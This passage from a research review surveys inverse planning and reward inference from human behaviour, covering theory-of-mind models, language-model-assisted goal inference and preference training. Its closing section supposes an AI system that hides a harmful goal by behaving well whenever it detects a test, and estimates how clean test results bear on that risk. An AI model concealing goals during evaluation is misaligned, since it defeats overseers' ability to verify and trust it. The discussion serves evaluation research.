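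A follow-up by Fisac, Gates and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), does cite Baker. Its model of the human uses softmax choice, for which it cites a 2014 chapter by Baker and Tenenbaum. In the paper's test, a simulated human wants one of four meals, and the robot must help to cook it without being told which. If the human wants soup and the robot expects salad, the human can wait instead of adding spinach, and the robot should infer that the human doesn't want salad. With β at 5, the pair cooked the right meal 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when the human ignored what the robot might infer and the robot used standard IRL. At β = 1, the rates were 29 and 24 per cent. All these figures assume that the robot's model of the human is correct. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement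 Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues presented a faster way to solve such games that also works without assuming a rational human.

### Why human error has to be modelled

In a 2015 post called *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that neither more data nor more computing power would solve the main problem in inferring what a person wants. With unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, a machine could predict everything the person does, but those predictions would not show what the person wants.

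Perfect prediction only lets a machine imitate a person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the machine must distinguish the mistakes from the rest of the behaviour, and predicting behaviour accurately doesn't show which parts are mistakes. According to Christiano, simple models of error work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He doubted that describing how people fall short of their goals would be any easier than describing human behaviour completely.

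Steinhardt and Evans show how misspecification, which means using a wrong model of human choice, can lead to false conclusions about values. If someone walks to a cafe that has closed, a program that assumes the person knew it was closed may infer that they like walks. In another example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. A rational agent would do the task on the first day or not at all, because finishing early is slightly better. After six days of waiting, a program that assumes rational choice with random noise assigns a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. When she finally does it, the program attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns roughly to its original estimate. A program that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

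A model can predict well despite an error of this kind. If someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth, a program that assumes they enjoy boring work would be right on 99 days out of 100. A more truthful model with even a small flaw could predict less well.

### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned the problem into a mathematical result. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour, mistakes included. Suppose someone who is offered coffee or tea always takes coffee. Three very different pairs of planner and reward function explain this equally well:

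| Planner | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | Choice | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the best option | 1 | 0 | Coffee | Coffee |
| Anti-rational: takes the worst option | −1 | 0 | Coffee | Tea |
| Fixed habit: takes coffee whatever it is worth | 0 | 0 | Coffee | Either |

The same construction works for any behaviour, and some planner can make any reward function fit what a person does. More observation does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the machine knows what the person would do in every situation. Baker's formula has the same ambiguity, because softmax choice depends on exp(β × Q), which stays the same if both β and Q change sign. The observer in Baker's model treats people as rational only because Baker assumes that β is positive.

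Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not help here. They measured the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that reproduces a person's behaviour must contain enough information to specify that behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The pairs in the table come close to this limit because each adds only a few instructions to a description of the behaviour. The proof assumes a computer language in which those instructions are short.

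A truthful account would also have to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that including such details makes a truthful account more complex than the empty explanations. They also point out that reversing the signs of both planner and reward hardly lengthens the program, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

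### Assumptions as a way out

People face the same problem, yet they regularly agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone, and suggest building a few of these into machines as priors. Baker's principle of rationality is a natural candidate, since it excludes the anti-rational planner. However, an observer who relies on it too strictly will also exclude real habits, such as the student's habit of walking past a food truck without thinking.

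Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the agent. A poker player may make the same bet because she wants to win money and trusts her cards, or because she wants her opponent to win and takes his confident manner as a sign of a strong hand. Her reasoning differs in the two cases, but someone would still have to work out what the states inside her head mean.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data, but they still needed assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that the machine knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks or that the person is close to rational.

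Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the planning of twelve simulated agents on small grids. The agents included naive and sophisticated discounters, short-sighted planners, and agents that were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them, each with and without random noise. After inferring an agent's rewards, they planned the best behaviour for those rewards and measured what percentage of the maximum true reward it earned. The table gives the results.

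| Method | Average of 12 agents | Rational agent | Noisily rational agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume a rational planner | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Assume a noisily rational planner | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Learn the planner, starting from a rational one | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Learn the planner from no starting point | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
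| Exact planning, no neural network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Learning the biases did better on average than assuming a fixed planner. But Shah and colleagues concluded that this benefit was much smaller than the loss from using a neural network, which plans only approximately. They based this on the rational agent, for which exact planning earned 98.1 per cent. The averages favour learning more than their conclusion suggests, because exact planning failed badly with some of the noisy agents. All the agents were simulated, however, and real people may have different biases in different tasks.

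Shah and colleagues' results support Christiano's argument. The version of their method that did not start from a rational planner inferred almost useless rewards, but it predicted behaviour better than the version that did. When they moved the walls, the first version predicted 72.4 per cent of the rational agent's actions, compared with 63.6 per cent for the second.

### Work of 2025 and 2026

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out an earlier result on how much can be learned when the planner is known. If an agent chooses by a softmax rule, its behaviour reveals the reward function only up to a "potential", an amount the agent gains on entering a state and loses on leaving it, which does not affect its choices. Not knowing the potential matters little unless the effects of actions change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports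 a 2022 proof that watching an agent in sufficiently different environments can make the inferred rewards usable in new ones, even if the rewards are not fully identified. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, however, remains no matter how many environments the machine observes.

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) accept that several reward functions may fit the evidence. They measure how much this uncertainty can reduce performance, and choose the option that does best under the least favourable of those reward functions. This protects against ambiguity only if the true reward function is among the candidates, and a wrong model of the planner may exclude it.

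People may also still be learning how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies "no-regret" learners, which roughly means learners that over time do about as well as if they had known the best option from the start. Their choices need not reveal how they rank the options they reject, so an observer cannot in general recover their full preferences. Guarantees on recovering them are possible if the learner follows the softmax rule, but the paper notes that a learner could follow it perfectly only if it already knew the value of every action.

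In games between several agents, the exact reward may be impossible to recover. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) therefore aims for a reward function that approximately preserves how an agent responds to others. This helps predict what the agent will do, but as the example of the coffee drinker shows, a reward function can reproduce someone's choices and still be the opposite of what they want.

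## Inverse planning with language models and AI assistants, 2020 to 2026

Even where Baker's assumptions about people hold, his method is hard to use outside a small maze, because someone must list the possible goals by hand and a program must work out how the agent would pursue each one. Even on a small grid, the food-truck model needed plans for hundreds of combinations of desires. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) worked with a doors-and-keys puzzle with about 100,000 possible states and a cybersecurity task with about 10³⁰.

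### Inferring a goal from a failed plan

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who included Tenenbaum, dealt with the second obstacle by changing the model of the agent. Baker's agent knows the best route and sometimes slips. Theirs looks ahead for a while, acts on a partial plan and then plans again. The number of situations it considers before it stops varies at random. While searching, it explores a situation s on the way to goal g with probability

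P(explore s) ∝ exp(−β × f(s, g))

where f is the estimated total cost of reaching the goal through s. This is softmax choice again, but it now describes the agent's thinking instead of its movements.

The observing program keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. When the agent moves, the program extends only the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the guesses that fit the move. It never has to plan for situations the agent does not come near.

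In one puzzle, an agent needs two keys to reach the blue gem it wants. It uses its first key on a door that brings it closer, then gets stuck. A planner that saw the whole puzzle would have no reason to open that door, but a short-sighted one would, so the program infers that the agent wanted the blue gem.

In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal in ten such paths, six of them inefficient or failed. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the new program's and at 0.51 with those of a Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) that used softmax actions. In the key puzzles, the new program took 0.86 seconds per step, compared with 154 for the IRL program. Three quarters of the way along a path, the new program ranked the true goal first 74 per cent of the time, while the IRL program did no better than chance, at 33 per cent. This was mainly because the IRL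 program could not finish its planning. A version of it that knew in advance which states the agent would visit reached 80 per cent. The gain in accuracy therefore comes mostly from saving computation, and is weak evidence that the new model describes agents better. The comparison with human observers is better evidence, because it used the version of the IRL program with advance knowledge.

Most of the paths came from simulated agents, but five people also solved puzzles. The program ranked their true goals first in 79 per cent of cases with three gems and 73 per cent with five possible words to spell. This small test goes beyond Baker's, which had no real goals to check against. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had value alignment in mind, and wrote that machines must understand how people fail to achieve their goals, and "not take that as evidence that those goals were never desired".

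Agents make other mistakes besides being short-sighted. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, 2026) learns a separate model of behaviour for each candidate goal from demonstrations, which may be inefficient or biased. When behaviour was systematically biased, this raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by more than 0.5 over methods that assume agents behave optimally. The method still requires preparation, because it needs demonstrations for every candidate goal.

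### Combining actions with instructions

People who want help usually speak as well as act. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), a person puts three plates on a table and asks an assistant for "the forks and knives". The request does not specify how many, but the assistant can infer the number from the plates.

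The assistant assumes that the person has a plan for both of them, carries out their own part and mentions some of the assistant's part. A language model estimates how likely the person's words would be if they were describing a given part of the plan. In simplified form, the assistant then computes

P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal) × P(goal)

The assistant leaves its own actions out of the evidence. Otherwise, it might infer from having stood still that the person's goal did not require its help. Finally, it chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals that remain possible. If someone asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it may choose the one that leads to more of the gems they might want.

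The table gives the average probability that each method assigned to the true goal in 30 key puzzles, each with four gems, and 25 household tasks. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, received the rules and a picture of the final scene.

| Method | Key puzzles | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and words | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | Not tested |
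| Human raters | 0.67 | Not tested |

The combined method's judgements about goals in the key puzzles correlated at 0.93 with the average ratings of 100 people. Judgements from actions alone were little better than guessing among the four gems, but actions helped a great deal when the words were ambiguous. The researchers wrote this ambiguity into the problems, so the results do not show how often real requests need this kind of inference. They measured how much the assistant helped by using a simulated person who planned as the assistant assumed. The program also still went through a complete list of goals and could not ask the person a question when it was unsure.

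### Language models as a source of hypotheses

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) began to remove the need for a fixed list of possible goals. In a game where an agent spells words with blocks, the program suggests words based on the blocks already in place. If "i" is on top of "n", it might suggest "pink". Inverse planning then checks whether the agent's moves make sense for that word. A language model can suggest goals in everyday situations, where nobody could list every possible goal beforehand.

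Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, had a language model propose 20 hypotheses about a person's preferences. The model estimated how likely the person's possible actions would be under each hypothesis, and the system combined these estimates using Bayes' rule. They adapted Baker's food trucks into a task where someone passes a Chinese restaurant, finds that a Japanese one is closed, and returns to the Chinese one. The best explanation is that the person likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. The combined system gave this explanation a probability of 48.4 per cent. Used alone, the same language model, GPT-4o, gave it 1.2 per cent, or 11.9 per cent when told to reason step by step. If all 20 hypotheses were treated as equally likely, each would have a probability of 5 per cent.

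On a benchmark about people looking for objects in a simulated apartment, the system using GPT-4 identified 67.5 per cent of goals correctly. GPT-4 alone identified 34.0 per cent, and people identified 74.0 per cent. Most of the gain over GPT-4 alone came from cases where the person looking had just updated a belief. The system made little progress on cases where that person's belief was false, the problem that had led Baker to model beliefs. It scored 46.6 per cent on them, and GPT-4 alone scored 42.7 per cent.

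Ying, a co-author of the 2024 assistant, went further and had a language model write the whole model of the agent and its surroundings. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model, turns instructions and pictures into a program that describes the possible states, actions, goals and beliefs. A successor to the 2020 algorithm then does the inference. They tested the system on all 78 of Baker's original food-truck scenes, on scenes of an astronaut crossing difficult ground to collect packages, and on versions of the key puzzles. The table gives correlations with people's average judgements.

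| Method | Trucks: beliefs | Trucks: desires | Astronaut: rewards | Astronaut: costs | Reusable keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Gemini writes the model and does the inference | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.08 | 0.45 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Gemini writes the model, Bayesian inference | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

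The second row matters most because it shows that a written description of the agent helped Gemini little without the Bayesian inference. The full system did about as well as Baker's hand-built model on beliefs but worse on desires. OpenAI's o3, a larger model trained to reason, matched or slightly beat the full system on several tasks, including astronaut costs and two of the five versions of the key puzzle. Stronger models have since replaced all the models in the table, so a separate inference program may now add less.

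Another way to combine language models with inverse planning is to use a small language model to steer a large one. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a small model first trains on simulated household behaviour. For each action, the system divides the small model's probability after training by its probability before training, then multiplies the large model's probability by that ratio. Bayesian inverse planning uses the adjusted probabilities to compare possible goals and beliefs. The method scored 81.3 per cent on the apartment benchmark, including its questions about beliefs, compared with 93.0 per cent for people.

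### Relationships and editable beliefs

Baker's old colleagues Saxe and Tenenbaum are among those now applying the approach to social relationships. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, add a cost for discomfort to the usual cost of effort:

discomfort = risk × (1 − I)ⁿ

The variable I measures how intimate a relationship is, from 0 to 1, and risk is how far an action exposes two people to each other. The exponent n sets how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy rises. If two people bite from the same burrito, an observer can infer that they are probably close. The inference is weaker if they were very hungry or had no knife within reach, just as a detour in Baker's maze is informative only if the agent passed up a gap. A language model generates alternatives to what the two people did and scores each option for effort, risk and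 how well it satisfies their goal.

In six experiments with 1,554 people, the model's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with changes in people's judgements. These correlations are between averages over many stories, which hide much of the variation. Chen and colleagues also adjusted how the model weights alternatives after seeing the results. A comparison with a simpler model that treated risky contact as a direct sign of intimacy is better evidence, because the simpler model could not reproduce the effects of hunger and effort.

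Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, instead train a neural network to infer beliefs and desires from paths. Simulated pedestrians choose among 24 places, some of which they wrongly believe to be closed. The network estimates each pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, then uses them with the current path to predict a destination. A user can change one belief, for example by marking a cafe as closed, and see how the prediction changes.

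The network identified a simulated pedestrian's destination 36.3 per cent of the time from the first half of the path, compared with 34.8 per cent for a Baker-style model built with knowledge of how the pedestrians moved. With the full path, the network scored 55.6 per cent and the Baker-style model 93.1 per cent. The network was poor at detecting false beliefs, with an F1 score of 0.33, and removing its belief estimates changed its destination predictions by less than one percentage point. It was also trained on the pedestrians' actual beliefs and desires, which are not available in records of real people.

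### When the observer does not understand the world

All these systems need a model of what actions cause. In *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment*, Uchiyama (2026) gives the example of an observer who has never heard of the postal service and sees someone post a letter. Inverse planning and IRL both search among goals the observer already knows, and none of those goals explains why anyone would put paper in a box. Uchiyama suggests that when this happens, the observer should look for hidden mechanisms in the environment, and may have to test them by acting.

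A language model trained on text about the post could supply the missing explanation, which is an advantage of the 2025 systems. Such a model helps less with a new technology or a private arrangement between two people. The system of Ying and colleagues also needs an explicit description of the possible actions and their effects. Uchiyama's paper is a short proposal without an experiment, but the difficulty it raises matters for value learning, because an observer with a wrong model of the world can find a sensible but false reason for what someone does.

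Uchiyama presented the paper at a workshop in Singapore on theory of mind for AI. The workshop's organisers, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), write in *ToM4AI 2026* that scientific and engineering aims differ. Cognitive scientists study human bias to learn how the mind works, while engineers usually treat bias as an error to correct. The high correlations with human judgement in much of this research therefore serve the scientific aim better than the engineering one.

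### Training on preferences

Developers align today's language models mainly by methods other than inverse planning. People or other AI models judge a model's outputs, often by choosing the better of two responses, and the developers train the model to produce outputs that score well. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) note in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* that developers also use expert demonstrations and outcomes that a program can verify.

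To learn from comparisons, developers commonly assume that each response has a reward r, and that someone prefers response X to response Y with probability

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_X − r_Y)))

This is softmax choice between two options. Softmax gives X a probability of

exp(βr_X) / (exp(βr_X) + exp(βr_Y))

and dividing top and bottom by exp(βr_X) produces the preference formula. A judge therefore picks the better of two responses exactly as often as one of Baker's agents picks the better of two actions, if β and the difference in value are the same.

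*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces this rule to the choice axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. Preference training did not get the rule from Baker; he and the developers of language models share an assumption that predates their work.

Inverse planning and preference training share a formula, but inverse planning needs a model of the world in which a person acts, while preference training needs only the person's judgement of the result. This makes preference training much easier to apply to essays, computer code or advice. However, preference training treats the judges' mistakes as random noise. If judges consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, the formula assigns a higher reward to confidence, and more judgements of the same kind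 will not correct the error.

Wiliński and colleagues bring IRL back into this process. Their method learns a reward from expert demonstrations alone by finding which of a small set of features distinguish the experts' responses from the language model's own. They report that the reward improved models both with and without earlier training on demonstrations. Because people can read the features, this reward is easier to inspect than a typical learned one. However, the method does not infer what the experts believed or were trying to achieve.

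### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects to the assumption behind both approaches, that people approximately maximise a fixed utility. Its first author, Zhi-Xuan, also led the work on short-sighted planners and the 2024 assistant. Like Evans and colleagues, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that human errors are systematic. They suggest modelling people as making good use of limited time and attention, which would explain many biases together instead of listing them one by one.

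Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also raise objections that a better model of error would not answer. Someone choosing between a career in music and one in medicine may be unable to rank them, yet not consider them equally good. The softmax formula can represent this only as a choice between equal rewards. People also form many preferences when asked, by weighing reasons and values, and their answers can change with the context. A fixed reward function leaves out these reasons. They therefore propose that an AI system follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects negotiate these standards.

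A defender of preference training could accept much of this and keep the formula. Developers could ask judges which response better meets an agreed standard, and treat the reward as a summary of those verdicts rather than a measure of anyone's whole set of values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other, and they do not present their case as decisive. Even with agreed standards, an assistant would still need to infer what people want. If asked for forks, for example, it has to work out how many. The objection is strongest against a general-purpose system that acts for someone over a long time, because that person's preferences may change along the way, partly through the system's own influence.

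### Inferring what AI agents want

Some researchers now apply the method to AI systems to try to infer their goals. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) has a program watch an environment and work out which parts of it are agents and what they are trying to do, without labels for the agents or their actions. The paper considers IRL relevant but concludes that IRL and its variants cannot be complete alignment strategies. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that the assumptions behind IRL are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

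An AI system may also behave differently when it detects a test. According to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), IRL can usually identify an agent's objectives only if the agent's behaviour does not depend on how the observer collects the data. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a system has a harmful goal and hides it during tests. If such a system would recognise every test, good behaviour is equally likely whether or not the goal is harmful, so the probability is still 10 per cent after a thousand clean results. If it would fail to recognise one test in a hundred on average, and misbehave whenever it did, 300 clean results would reduce the probability to about 0.5 per cent.
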